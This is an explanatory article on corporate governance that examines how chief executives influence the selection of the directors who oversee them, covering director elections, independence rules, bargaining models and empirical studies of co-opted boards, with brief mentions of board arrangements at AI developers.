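# Overseers chosen by the executives they oversee: company boards and AI developers

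## Who appoints a company's overseers?

The board of directors has the highest authority inside a company. The chief executive runs the business from day to day, while the board hires the chief executive, judges how the business is doing and finds a replacement if necessary. Directors are overseers in the sense that they have formal power to question, block or remove a company's executives. Yet the chief executive often helps choose the directors, which may make them less willing to refuse the chief executive's requests. The same concern now applies to developers of advanced AI, some of which have unusual arrangements for choosing directors, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary listed companies.

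### What the board is for

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its corporate law is the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the company. In an account of its own governance, the AI developer Anthropic describes the standard structure, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff.

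Large companies have such a body because their owners are rarely the people who make the decisions. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit Berle and Means with first documenting this separation of ownership and control, in 1932, and describe the problems it can cause. Managers may strike deals with the company that enrich themselves, work less hard than they could, spend the company's money on their own comforts, or expand the business further than shareholders want. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argue that organisations survive despite these problems because one group proposes decisions and carries them out while another approves them and monitors the results. They found the same division in nonprofits. If a chief executive wants to buy a competitor, for instance, the board decides whether the purchase goes ahead and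 later judges how it turned out.

All of this depends on directors being willing to turn down executives, and the two groups overlap. The chief executive normally sits on the board and at many companies chairs it. Only about 40% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have an independent chair, according to ISS-Corporate's *Proxy Season 2026* (2026).

### One seat, step by step

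*An Introduction to the Law of Corporations*, an open casebook from H2O, explains that when a director leaves between shareholders' meetings, the remaining directors can appoint a replacement unless the company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise. If a director of a listed company retires in October and the next meeting is in May, the replacement may serve for seven months before any shareholder votes on them.

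Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, has required companies to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, collected these disclosures for appointments from 2010 to 2019. Companies gave the source for only 5,590 of 20,746 appointments. Of those 5,590 directors, search firms recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, chief executives about 15% and other executives about 5%. Ferri and colleagues think the true share for chief executives is higher. Within the same company, the source was more likely to be missing when the new director had a direct connection to the chief executive or was over 70. Both traits are more common among the people chief executives recommend.

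The chief executive may also have influenced an appointment when the company discloses that a search firm recommended the director. About a quarter of the directors whom search firms recommended already had a direct connection to the board they were joining, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

The name then goes to the nominating committee, the board committee that proposes candidates. Stock exchange rules bar executives from this committee at most listed companies, so the chief executive has no vote at this step, but he can still suggest people, meet the candidates and tell the committee what he thinks of them. For *The Nominating Committee Process* (2014), Clune, Hermanson and colleagues interviewed 20 members of such committees, who described the chief executive's influence as anything from slight to "near total control by the CEO". Many of the interviewees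 had personal or professional ties to the chief executive, and nearly all the committees looked for "chemistry", meaning someone the existing group would be comfortable with. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common each pattern is, but they show that a chief executive can have a lot of influence without sitting on the committee. Ferri and colleagues report that in 2011 Hewlett-Packard's committee let the newly appointed chief executive, Leo Apotheker, join the group that was looking for directors. The process produced four candidates with professional ties to him, and investors objected loudly.

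There are reasonable arguments for consulting the chief executive about new directors. The chief executive knows which skills the board lacks and will have to work with whoever is appointed. *The CEO's Role in Board Selection*, a defence of the practice, adds that the committee chooses by criteria approved by the whole board, which includes the chief executive. It calls a process "totally dysfunctional" if it bars the chief executive's advice until after the committee has decided.

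After the committee chooses its candidates, the company sends shareholders a slate, a list with one name for each open seat. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, assume that chief executives at least approve this list.

### Why the slate almost always wins

Shareholders rarely have anyone else to vote for. Delaware's default rule, set out in the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, is election by plurality, in which the candidates with the most votes win the seats. If eight people stand for eight seats, each needs only one vote to win. Shareholders who dislike a candidate can withhold their votes, but this doesn't give the seat to anyone else.

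Many companies have replaced the default with a rule that a candidate needs a majority, but candidates still rarely lose. *Director Elections* (Kumar and McGowan, 2026) reports average support of 95.7% for candidates at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American firms, between January and mid-May 2026. Twenty-five candidates received less than half the votes, but fifteen of them were still elected because their companies had no majority rule.

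A sitting director who fails to win a majority does not automatically leave the board, because under Delaware law directors hold office until a successor takes over or they resign or are removed. Some companies have policies under which such a director offers to resign, but the board can decline the offer. Castro, Çelikmen and Soro (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, counted 63 American candidates without majority support in 2026. By late August, four had left their boards, and boards had rejected the resignations of 11.

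A dissatisfied shareholder can put up a rival candidate. According to FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Companies To Include Shareholder Nominees For Director*, which describes an earlier version of the rules, such a candidate would ordinarily lose unless the shareholder paid to solicit votes. Rule changes have since made challenges easier, but most shareholders still have little reason to start one, because a campaign takes money and effort while any gain from a better board goes to all the shareholders.

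So support of 96% is weak evidence about who chose the directors, because shareholders might approve of the candidates or might hardly look at them. They do distinguish a little between directors. Governance Intelligence's *Governance chairs remain under pressure* (2026) puts median support at 98% for all Russell 3000 directors and 94.1% for those who chair governance committees, which commonly handle nominations as well. Investors who dislike a board's make-up seem to blame these chairs, but a gap of about four points is far too small to defeat them.

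Directors normally face election every year, though a company may divide its board into as many as three classes, with one class standing each year. To stay on, a director has to appear on the slate again, which gives the chief executive another chance to influence the choice. Removing a director mid-term is harder. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can do so without giving a reason, unless the board is divided into classes, in which case they usually need cause. A chief executive with few shares lacks this power but may be able to have the director replaced on next year's slate.

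### Formal and effective appointers

In the example of the October vacancy, the board is the formal appointer in October and the shareholders are in May, because their votes give the new director the post. The effective appointer is the person whose wishes decided who would get it. If the chief executive suggested a former colleague, the committee liked her and nobody proposed anyone else, then the chief executive was the effective appointer, though no record of the votes would show it. A committee that drops a candidate because it expects the chief executive to object has also let him decide, perhaps without his saying anything.

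Someone outside the company can also be the one who effectively chooses a director. In the disclosures that Ferri and colleagues studied, shareholders were the source of nearly 10% of the directors, and almost all of these came from agreements that entitled an investor, often an activist fund, to name someone. The board and the shareholders still followed the usual procedure, but the investor had made the choice.

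A director's appointment channel includes who proposes her, who decides, who renews her term and who can remove her. A chief executive who had no part in choosing a director may still have a large say in whether she stays. Outsiders seldom see any of this, so researchers often use dates instead. Coles and colleagues, for example, measured "co-option" as the share of board seats held by directors who joined after the chief executive took office.

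### Nonprofits and founders

Nonprofits have no shareholders to elect their boards. Some have members who do so, and Delaware law provides for such elections. Many others have no voting members besides the directors, so the directors fill every vacancy and renew one another's terms, an arrangement called a self-perpetuating board. OpenAI's nonprofit had such a board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A body attached to a company can work the same way. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust select part of the company's board, and under the trust's original design they also elect later trustees.

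On a self-perpetuating board, the directors who formally appoint new members can easily be the ones who actually choose them, and an executive has no outside electorate to win over. Independent-minded directors can keep choosing others like themselves. The danger is that a board that has grown close to its chief executive can do the same, and no shareholder can vote it out.

In a company with a controlling founder, one person may control every step of choosing directors. Founders often keep control through shares that carry extra votes, which Delaware law allows. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) treats a company as controlled when one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and exempts it from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee. If the founder is also chief executive, the board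 has to judge the person who can elect and remove its members.

Such a board can still oppose the chief executive, but its directors risk losing their seats. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a Delaware dispute, the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Klaassen, who held a majority of the votes. He then used those votes to try to remove two directors and fill the empty seats with his own choices. The court held that he could not challenge his dismissal but that he had validly removed one of the two directors.

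### What "independent" means

The usual safeguard against a captive board is to require independent directors. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director counts as independent only if the board itself determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Specific ties also disqualify a director, including having worked for the company within the past three years, having received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period (apart from directors' fees and some deferred pay), and working for a firm whose business with the company exceeds a set limit. Certain jobs held by close relatives and some links to the company's auditor also disqualify a director.

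Every item on the list is a tie of employment, money or family. The list does not cover how directors are chosen, so a director whom the chief executive recruited and recommended can pass every specific test. The board may weigh other facts when it makes its general judgement, but the rules do not require it to count the chief executive's recommendation against a director.

Delaware's judges have taken a similar view. In *Aronson v. Lewis*, a shareholder wanted to sue on the company's behalf over its employment agreement with Fink, who owned 47% of the stock. Shareholders must normally ask the board to act before bringing such a suit, unless there is reason to doubt that the directors could judge the request impartially. The shareholder argued that they could not, because Fink had "personally selected" every one of them. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument, writing that selection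 by those in control "is the usual way a person becomes a corporate director" and that independence generally depends on the care and responsibility a director brings to the work. The shareholder needed particular facts showing that the directors were beholden to Fink.

The legislature has since put a similar principle into the Delaware Code. When a court asks whether a director was disinterested in a transaction, the fact that an interested person nominated the director is not "of itself" evidence against the director. The exchange's criteria for independence, which leave out how a director was chosen, also carry weight in court. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under those criteria, the court starts from a strong presumption that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party.

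This is a sensible rule for lawsuits. If selection by a controlling shareholder were enough to disqualify a director, hardly anyone on the board of a controlled company could approve a deal with that shareholder. But the judges were deciding who has to prove what, and they did not need to measure how directors behave. Their rule leaves open whether a director chosen by the chief executive votes against management less readily, and waits longer to dismiss a failing chief executive, than one chosen by somebody else.

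## Why might overseers defer to the person who chose them?

A director who got her seat through the chief executive might defer to him because she already agreed with him, feels she owes him, hopes he will keep her on or recommend her elsewhere, or finds it painful to oppose a friend. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they look alike from outside because in each case she votes yes. The differences should show when the chief executive leaves, because only some of the reasons will still apply.

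### Choosing people who already agree

The simplest explanation is that the director already agreed with the executive who chose her. A chief executive who wants to grow by buying competitors recommends someone who has spent her career arguing for acquisitions. She votes for his acquisitions because she believes in them, and would do so even if he had no say over her next term. Appointing relatives or business associates invites scrutiny, but a chief executive can also influence the board more subtly by nominating independent directors with particular expertise or experience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022).

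If directors defer mainly because they already shared the views of the chief executive who chose them, a director's opinions should show this before she joins the board, and she should keep those opinions after the chief executive leaves. For example, a director who favors buying competitors will support a successor who keeps buying them, but she may become the most difficult person on the board if the successor wants to sell them.

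Outsiders rarely know what a director thought of a company before joining its board. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studies analysts at brokerage firms who had published recommendations on a company's shares and later became directors of that company. They met the regulatory definition of independence, but 82% of their recommendations had been "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 57% of all other analysts' recommendations. They had also performed poorly relative to their peers, so better judgement is unlikely to explain their enthusiasm. The companies that appointed them were more likely than others to have managers on the nominating committee.

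The analysts were enthusiastic before they were appointed, so gratitude for the seat cannot explain their enthusiasm. Hope of a seat might, since an analyst who wants to become a director has a reason to write kindly about the company. Cohen and colleagues found that the optimism was strongest when the company stood to gain most from it, which is also consistent with this explanation. Former analysts are also unusual directors, and recommending a company's shares is quite different from voting on its board. Even so, these companies managed to fill independent seats with people who viewed them much more favorably than the typical informed outsider did.

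### Gratitude

A board seat brings pay, standing and contacts, and a director may feel indebted to the person who got it for her. In Bloomberg Law's *Creditors Hurt When Independent Directors Guide Bankruptcies* (2021), the law professor Jared Ellias says "it's hard to take seriously the notion" that people can act without loyalty to whoever hired them. This is a judgement about human nature, and nobody has measured how indebted directors feel. Coles and colleagues similarly assume that directors, whether or not they count as independent, will give their allegiance to a chief executive who was involved in their appointment.

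If directors keep quiet out of gratitude to the chief executive who chose them, they should become more demanding once he leaves, because they owe his successor nothing. Researchers can look for this change directly in China, where they can see how individual directors voted. By the same reasoning, directors who were already on the board when he arrived would not have held back at all, because he did not choose them.

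Measures based on appointment dates fit the gratitude explanation best. When a new chief executive takes over, co-option drops to about zero because the existing directors all joined before him. That drop is correct if the directors were loyal to his predecessor out of gratitude. But if the predecessor had picked people who dislike confrontation, the measure would drop to zero even though the board was as compliant as before.

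### The next appointment

A director may also defer because she is thinking about her next post. This gives her a reason to favour the person who appointed her only if that person also influences whether she gets it. When the chief executive leaves, her deference should shift to his successor, provided the successor has a similar say over board nominations. It should fade if she is about to retire and wants no other seat.

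*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of research on boards, describes a model by Warther in which directors withhold doubts about the chief executive because they fear losing their seats. Each director privately receives a signal about the chief executive's ability, and a director who reveals a bad signal risks removal if she turns out to be in the minority. Suppose five of eight directors have doubts and none knows about the others. Each may say nothing, and the board keeps a chief executive whom most of its members would rather replace.

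This motive is easier to see in bankruptcy than on ordinary boards, because the posts are short and the same few people hand out many of them. In Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a failing company, the business usually keeps running while a court oversees a settlement with its creditors. If a private equity fund owns the company, the creditors may accuse the fund of taking money out before the collapse. The existing board has a conflict of interest, so the company appoints outside experts as directors with the power to investigate and settle the claims. The fund has often helped choose these directors.

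*The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2023) describes the case of Nine West, a shoe retailer whose creditors alleged that its owner, the private equity fund Sycamore Partners, had looted more than $1 billion. In August 2017 the board appointed two bankruptcy experts who said they had no earlier ties to Sycamore or Nine West. The creditors objected that Sycamore was behind the appointments, but the court let the new directors take charge of the claims. The directors blocked the creditors from suing on their own and settled for about $100 million. The creditors might have won much less than $1 billion in court, so the size of the settlement alone does not show that the directors were lenient.

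Ellias and his co-authors collected data on large companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. The share claiming to have an independent director rose from 3.7% to 48.3%. Private equity funds owned about half of the companies that appointed such directors. Unsecured creditors, who have no collateral and usually the most to lose, recovered on average 20% less at companies with a bankruptcy director, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the companies and their bankruptcies.

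The researchers suggest that these directors have an "auditioning bias", handling each case with the next client in mind. They identified "super-repeaters" with a median of 13 directorships. About 44% of those directorships were at companies that went bankrupt while the person was on the board or in the year before. The super-repeaters also had strong ties to two leading bankruptcy law firms. A fund that loses one company in bankruptcy still owns others, and its lawyers have other clients, so a director has reason to please them even after the case is over. The usual tests of independence do not detect this.

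Ellias and colleagues accept that the companies appointing these directors may have been in worse shape than the others, which would also reduce what creditors get back. The repeat appointments could also be innocent, since few people know this work and companies want experience. And the 20% gap is between companies with and without bankruptcy directors, so it can't show whether directors defer because they hope for another appointment or because they feel loyal to whoever gave them the current one. The finding justifies suspicion of the arrangement, but the evidence that directors are motivated by future appointments is mainly the pattern of repeated hiring.

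They propose changing who has to approve the director. A court would treat a bankruptcy director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors whose claims are at risk supported the appointment. The director would then have to satisfy both sides to get the work. The dispute has continued. Miller (2024) asks whether such directors can be independent of the parties that appoint them, since they also negotiate with and investigate those parties. In *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026), Herrick reports that the use of bankruptcy directors is still growing, and that supporters value their expertise and their help in managing conflicts with owners.

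### Friendship

Friendship makes it harder for a director to object. A director who votes to dismiss someone she has known for twenty years may lose the friendship, and perhaps mutual friends too. People with similar education and careers may also find each other's reasoning persuasive without being close. The nominating committee members who told Clune and colleagues that they looked for "chemistry" were partly choosing people who would easily get along and agree.

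Unlike gratitude, friendship doesn't depend on who proposed the director. A friend who joined the board years before the chief executive took over may be just as lenient with him as a friend he recruited, though a count of co-opted directors would include only the recruit. Friendship also tends to grow with time. Coles and colleagues quote the corporate governance specialist Nell Minow, who thinks it is human nature for directors to find it harder to press a chief executive for answers the longer they serve. When the chief executive leaves, directors who held back out of friendship should become more critical, unless his successor comes from the same social circle.

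Researchers can measure these ties only crudely. As Adams and colleagues explain, studies of ties between outside directors and the chief executive almost always sort the directors into two groups, independent and "gray", which covers anyone with a reported social or professional tie. A close friend and a distant business acquaintance can therefore both be classed as gray, while a friend whose tie is unreported is classed as independent.

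### A bargain over the next director

None of this explains why the existing directors would let a chief executive bring in people who will go easy on him. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) gave an answer that much of the later research builds on. In its model, directors who want the company to do well still agree to a less watchful board.

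The company starts with a chief executive of unknown ability. The board revises its estimate of his ability after a first period of results, and dismisses him if the estimate is too low. Otherwise he and the board bargain over his pay and who will fill the vacant board seats. The new board then decides how hard to look for further evidence about his ability. It can still replace him if that evidence is bad, and the company's final profits depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

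The chief executive would prefer that the board not gather more evidence about him. It has already decided to keep him, so more evidence can only put his job at risk, and he values the job for more than the salary. He has bargaining power because he appears to be better than his replacement would be. If the talks fail, the board has to risk hiring a newcomer.

How hard the board looks depends on its members' distaste for monitoring, a number that captures how much they dislike checking up on the chief executive. Let *p* be the chance that the board discovers the truth about him, *G* the amount the company gains on average if it does, and *κ* the distaste. The board chooses *p* to make

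*pG* − *κd*(*p*)

as large as possible, where *d*(*p*) is a cost that climbs more and more steeply as *p* rises. A board with a higher *κ* settles for a lower *p*. In this model independence is a matter of behaviour, so a director with no ties to the company at all can have a strong distaste for monitoring. Gratitude, friendship and hope of another post could each raise *κ*, and the bargain works in the same way whichever of them is responsible.

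The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a good chief executive adds $10 million to the company's value and a bad one destroys $20 million. After a successful first period, the board thinks there is an 80% chance that its chief executive is good, so he is worth $4 million on average. An untested replacement is worth nothing on average. If the board learns that its chief executive is bad, it replaces him and avoids the $20 million loss. There is a 20% chance that he is bad, so finding out whether he is good or bad is worth $4 million on average (*G* = $4 million).

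Suppose the directors' distaste is $2.5 million and *d*(*p*) is *p* squared. They then do best with *p* at 80%, which gives a 16% chance of dismissal (80% of 20%). Suppose keeping the job is worth $5 million to the chief executive, apart from his pay. The table shows the gains and losses from bringing in directors who would look less closely, compared with the board's own choice of 80%.

| Chance the board learns the truth | Chance of dismissal | Loss to the existing directors | Gain to the chief executive | Average value of the company |
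|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | none | none | $7.2 million |
| 70% | 14% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $6.8 million |
| 60% | 12% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $6.4 million |
| 50% | 10% | $225,000 | $300,000 | $6.0 million |

Moving from 80% to 70% costs the existing directors only $25,000 by their own reckoning, because the work and unpleasantness they avoid make up for most of the value the company loses. The chief executive gains $100,000. A $100,000 raise would give him the same gain but cost the board the full amount, so the directors give way on the vacant seats before they give way on pay. This stops being true at 60%, because moving to 50% would cost them another $125,000 and gain him only $100,000. A chief executive who is slightly better than his likely replacement might get part of the way to 60%, while an exceptional one could get there and win a raise as well. The shareholders do worst,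 because the company is worth $800,000 less at 60% than at 80% and they save no effort in return.

We should therefore expect boards to become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and more independent when a new one arrives with nothing yet to bargain with. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) tested this in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, using more than 87,000 yearly observations of American listed companies from 1918 to 2011, covering over 16,000 chief executives. They followed the same companies, and often the same chief executives, over time. As expected, independence rose when a new chief executive took over and fell during their tenure, faster after good results.

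The changes were tiny, though. The independent share of the board fell by 0.14 percentage points for each year of the chief executive's tenure. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. When the chief executive changed, the share rose by about half a percentage point, equivalent to one in twenty boards of that size replacing one dependent director with an independent one. A company's board decades earlier was a far better guide to the board's independence than anything about its chief executive.

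There may be more bargaining than these numbers show, because Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. A chief executive who replaced sceptical outsiders with friendly ones would raise *κ* without changing that count. Their results after 2002 also suggest that chief executives can bargain for other things instead. Once the stock exchanges required most directors to be independent, board independence no longer fell as the chief executive's tenure grew, but long-serving chief executives became more likely than before to be made chair as well.

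Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, fitted a bargaining model to data and found that most of the surplus goes into the chief executive's pay. This is slightly at odds with the idea that boards give up seats before pay, although a star chief executive in the original model can win both.

The model also complicates comparisons between boards. If chief executives who succeed get friendlier boards, then companies with friendly boards will tend to have chief executives who performed well early on. A researcher who finds few dismissals at those companies has to separate the effect of lenient directors from the effect of having less reason to dismiss anyone.

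### When a friendly board serves the owners

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, owners lose when the board monitors the chief executive less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) showed how owners could gain from less monitoring. It assumes that directors advise the chief executive as well as monitor him, and that they need his information for both.

A chief executive considering a new factory may know that demand in the region is uncertain. If he tells the directors, they can help him choose a better site or a smaller plant, but they also learn enough to cancel a project he wants for his own reasons. The more closely they monitor him, the more likely they are to cancel it, so he may hide his doubts from a strict board. The directors then give poor advice, and they also monitor him badly because they don't know what to look for. A friendlier board is less likely to use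 the information against him, so he shares it.

On this view, owners might knowingly choose directors with some sympathy for management so that the chief executive will share information with them. The right amount of sympathy depends on how useful the board's advice is and how far the chief executive's aims differ from the owners'. Once the chief executive is willing to share information, making the board friendlier weakens monitoring without any further benefit. The argument is weaker where owners can learn about the business from other sources, such as auditors.

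Adams and colleagues describe another argument for weaker boards, based on a model by Almazan and Suarez. A chief executive may have to make a personal sacrifice to improve the company's prospects. If a strong board can later cut his pay by threatening to replace him, he won't benefit from the sacrifice and has no reason to make it. He has more reason to make it if the board is too weak to carry out the threat.

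There is some evidence of the advisory role. Graham and colleagues found that when companies hired a chief executive from outside, the board became less independent at first and more independent later, the reverse of the usual pattern. They suggest that newcomers benefit from the advice of directors who know the company from inside. Some researchers have also linked co-opted boards to more innovation, which a chief executive might pursue more readily if he doesn't expect to lose his job over one failure.

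But investors do not seem to think powerful chief executives are good for the company overall. Graham and colleagues studied share prices when chief executives died in office, since a death is less likely than a dismissal to be a response to the company's performance. Returns around the announcement were about 3% higher when the chief executive had been powerful, meaning a founder, the chair of the board or someone who had served for a long time. If these chief executives had earned their power by being better than any replacement, the shares should have done worse. The researchers think it more likely that they had become entrenched, with boards too weak to remove them.

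## Do directors who arrive after the chief executive monitor less?

Directors who joined the board during a chief executive's time in office may go easier on him out of gratitude, friendship or hope of another term. Coles and colleagues tested this on companies in the S&P 1500, a group of large, medium-sized and small listed American firms, using nearly 19,000 yearly observations from 1996 to 2010. They looked at whether boards with more of these directors reacted less to bad results, paid the chief executive more and let him invest more.

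### Measuring co-option

The main measure counts every director who joined under the current chief executive as co-opted, whether independent or not:

co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors

A director who joined last month counts for as much here as one who has sat beside the chief executive for ten years. Coles and colleagues thought that co-opted directors might gain influence, and grow closer to the chief executive, the longer they served. They therefore added a version that weights directors by their years on the board:

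tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors ÷ years served by all directors

Their other new measure counts the independent directors whom the chief executive had no part in choosing, at least not as chief executive:

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Suppose a board has ten directors. The chief executive has held his job and his board seat for 9 years. Three independent directors have served for 12 years each. The other six, also independent, joined during his time in office and have 15 years of service between them. These six are co-opted, so co-option is 0.6. They account for 15 of the board's 60 years of service (9 + 36 + 15), so tenure-weighted co-option is only 0.25. Nine of the ten directors are independent, which makes independence 0.9, but only three of the ten are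 both independent and not co-opted, which makes non-co-opted independence 0.3.

The company can truthfully tell its shareholders that 90% of the board is independent, although six of those nine directors joined after the chief executive took office. Whether 0.6 or 0.25 is the better figure depends on how boards reach decisions. Each director has one vote, which supports using the simple count of 0.6. But if long-serving directors sway the others before a vote, the weighted figure of 0.25 may be more accurate.

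Suppose that two years later, one of the three directors who joined before the chief executive retires and a new independent director takes the seat. Co-option rises to 0.7, tenure-weighted co-option rises to 0.41, and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.2. Independence stays at 0.9. If an outsider then replaced the chief executive, non-co-opted independence would rise to 0.9, even though the other nine directors had not changed.

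Across the sample, an average of 69% of a board's directors were independent, and 47% were co-opted, meaning they had joined after the chief executive took office. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.07), so a board's independence on paper was almost no help in predicting how many of its members had arrived under the current chief executive.

### Dismissals

Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Researchers call the strength of this link turnover-performance sensitivity. If co-opted directors monitor less, the link should be weaker on boards that have more of them.

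Companies often present a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues used a rough rule and treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced. By this rule, a chief executive was forced out in 2.5% of the yearly observations. They also identified the board that made each decision. For a company whose shareholders met in March, they used the board elected that March if the chief executive left in August, and the board elected the year before if he left in February.

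They then estimated this equation:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α*₀ + *α*₁(*C* × *R*) + *α*₂*R* + *α*₃*C* + *α*₄*I* + controls

*P* is the chance that the chief executive is forced out in a given year, *C* is co-option and *I* is independence. *R* is the return on the company's shares over the previous year minus the return on the market. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dismissal, a standard way to keep the estimated chance between 0 and 1. The controls include the company's size, the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, and whether he chairs the board. Each company has its own baseline, so the estimates depend on how dismissals varied over time within each company, not on differences between companies.

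The most important term, *C* × *R*, lets the effect of returns depend on co-option. When *R* rises by one unit, the log-odds of dismissal change by *α*₂ + *α*₁*C*. The estimates were −2.153 for *α*₂ and 2.021 for *α*₁. With no co-opted directors, the sum is −2.153, so good returns make dismissal much less likely and bad returns much more likely. The sum moves towards zero as co-option rises, and is only −0.132 on a fully co-opted board.

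The researchers converted these estimates from log-odds into proportional changes in the chance of dismissal. The paper's text and its table note define the units differently, and the last column below uses the text's definition.

| Level of co-option | Sensitivity | Change in the chance of dismissal if the return is 10 percentage points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.331 | up about 13% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | −0.476 | up about 5% |
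| Fully co-opted board | −0.092 | up about 1% |

The share of co-opted directors has a standard deviation of 0.32 across boards. On a ten-seat board, an increase of that size means going from about five co-opted directors to eight, and the sensitivity of dismissal to share returns drops by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, share returns have almost no bearing on whether the chief executive keeps his job. However, the chance of dismissal is small to begin with. A 13% increase only raises it from 2.5% to 2.8%, so even an average board seldom dismisses its chief executive after one mediocre year.

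Independence had no detectable effect on the same sensitivity. The co-option result held when the researchers also let independence and other governance features alter the effect of returns. It also held for tenure-weighted co-option, with sensitivity weakening from −1.539 to −0.577. The estimates use only 2,152 observations because giving each company its own baseline means leaving out companies that never had a forced departure. With industry baselines instead, the researchers could use a much larger sample and got very similar results.

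The result is less secure after accounting for the chief executive's tenure. Co-option rises with tenure, and the chief executive's power probably does too, so high co-option might simply reflect a long-serving and powerful chief executive. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that tenure could predict and used what was left. The link with dismissals remained but passed only the loosest of the usual tests for statistical significance, and it failed even that test when other governance features could also alter the effect of returns. The tenure-weighted measure of co-option held up under the same treatment. They also checked whether co-opted directors were merely inexperienced and slow to act, and found no sign that the board's average experience explained the result.

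The regression shows that share returns make less difference to whether a chief executive leaves when more of the board is co-opted. The usual summary is broader. Pokharel (2015), in *Co-Opted Boards (Digest Summary)*, tells investors that boards with more co-opted members are less likely to fire an underperforming chief executive. But the coefficient on co-option itself, *α*₃, is large and positive (3.817). Taken at face value, it means that chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to leave before 60, even after very poor returns.

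This need not mean that co-opted boards are strict. Co-option rises until the chief executive leaves, so within any one company departures tend to come when it is high, and controlling for tenure may not fully remove this pattern. The age rule may also contribute, because it counts a chief executive who retires happily at 58, after fifteen good years, as dismissed. Such retirements have little to do with recent share returns. If they are more common on heavily co-opted boards, they would weaken the measured sensitivity of dismissals to returns even if those boards treated failure as severely as any other. Better records of why each chief executive left would help distinguish lenient boards from early retirements.

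### Pay and investment

Chief executive pay is a useful second test because measuring it doesn't require guessing why anyone left. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, pay was about 7% higher, or roughly $345,000 a year for a chief executive on average pay. Pay was more than 20% higher when the whole board was co-opted than when none of it was. These figures account for the company's size and performance and the chief executive's tenure. Boards that were more independent did not pay less, and in some versions of the analysis they paid slightly more.

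Higher pay could be fair compensation for risk, since a chief executive whose wealth depends on the share price might reasonably ask for more than one with a secure salary. To check this, Coles and colleagues measured pay-performance sensitivity, the amount a chief executive gains from his shares and options when the share price rises by 1%. The average was $789,000. It was about 12% lower when co-option was one standard deviation higher, but if there were no real link, an estimate at least that far from zero would still occur about 11% of the time. The tenure-weighted measure of co-option gave slightly stronger evidence. These results are weak evidence that co-opted boards tie pay less closely to results, but they make risk a less likely explanation for the higher pay, because they show no sign that these chief executives carried extra risk.

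Investment also rose slightly with co-option. The average company spent 5.2% of its assets each year on capital investment such as buildings and equipment. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with an increase of about 3% in that figure, to just under 5.4%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared companies within the same industry and year. They also could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful, since it could come from a chief executive building an empire or from one pursuing good projects that a suspicious board would have turned down.

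Other researchers have tested more directly whether the money was well spent. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) found that companies invest more, and sell off less, the longer a chief executive stays. Investment varied over a chief executive's tenure about as much as it does between good and bad economic times, and its quality fell as he gained control of the board. *Co-opted boards and bidder performance* (Shams, Luong and Ovi, 2025) examined 8,939 acquisitions that American companies announced between 1999 and 2019. When the buyer's board was more co-opted, share prices reacted worse to the announcement and the buyer paid a higher premium. The effect was weaker where large institutions, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares, as one would expect if outside owners do some of the monitoring that the board neglects. The acquisitions are stronger evidence than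 the rise in spending, because investors were judging particular decisions that boards normally have to approve.

### Two groups of independent directors

The usual measure of board independence does not distinguish independent directors who joined before the chief executive from those who joined later. In the sample, the two groups were almost the same size.

| Average share of board seats | Joined after the chief executive took office | Already on the board | Total |
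|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Not independent | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Coles and colleagues repeated their analysis for each group of independent directors. The next table converts their estimates into the difference associated with one more seat in ten.

| Outcome | One more co-opted independent director | One more non-co-opted independent director |
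|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and dismissal | weaker | stronger |
| Chief executive's pay | about 2.6% higher | about 2.1% lower |
| Chief executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price | about $50,000 lower | about $36,000 higher (weak evidence) |
| Yearly investment, as a share of assets | about 0.05 points higher | about 0.06 points lower |

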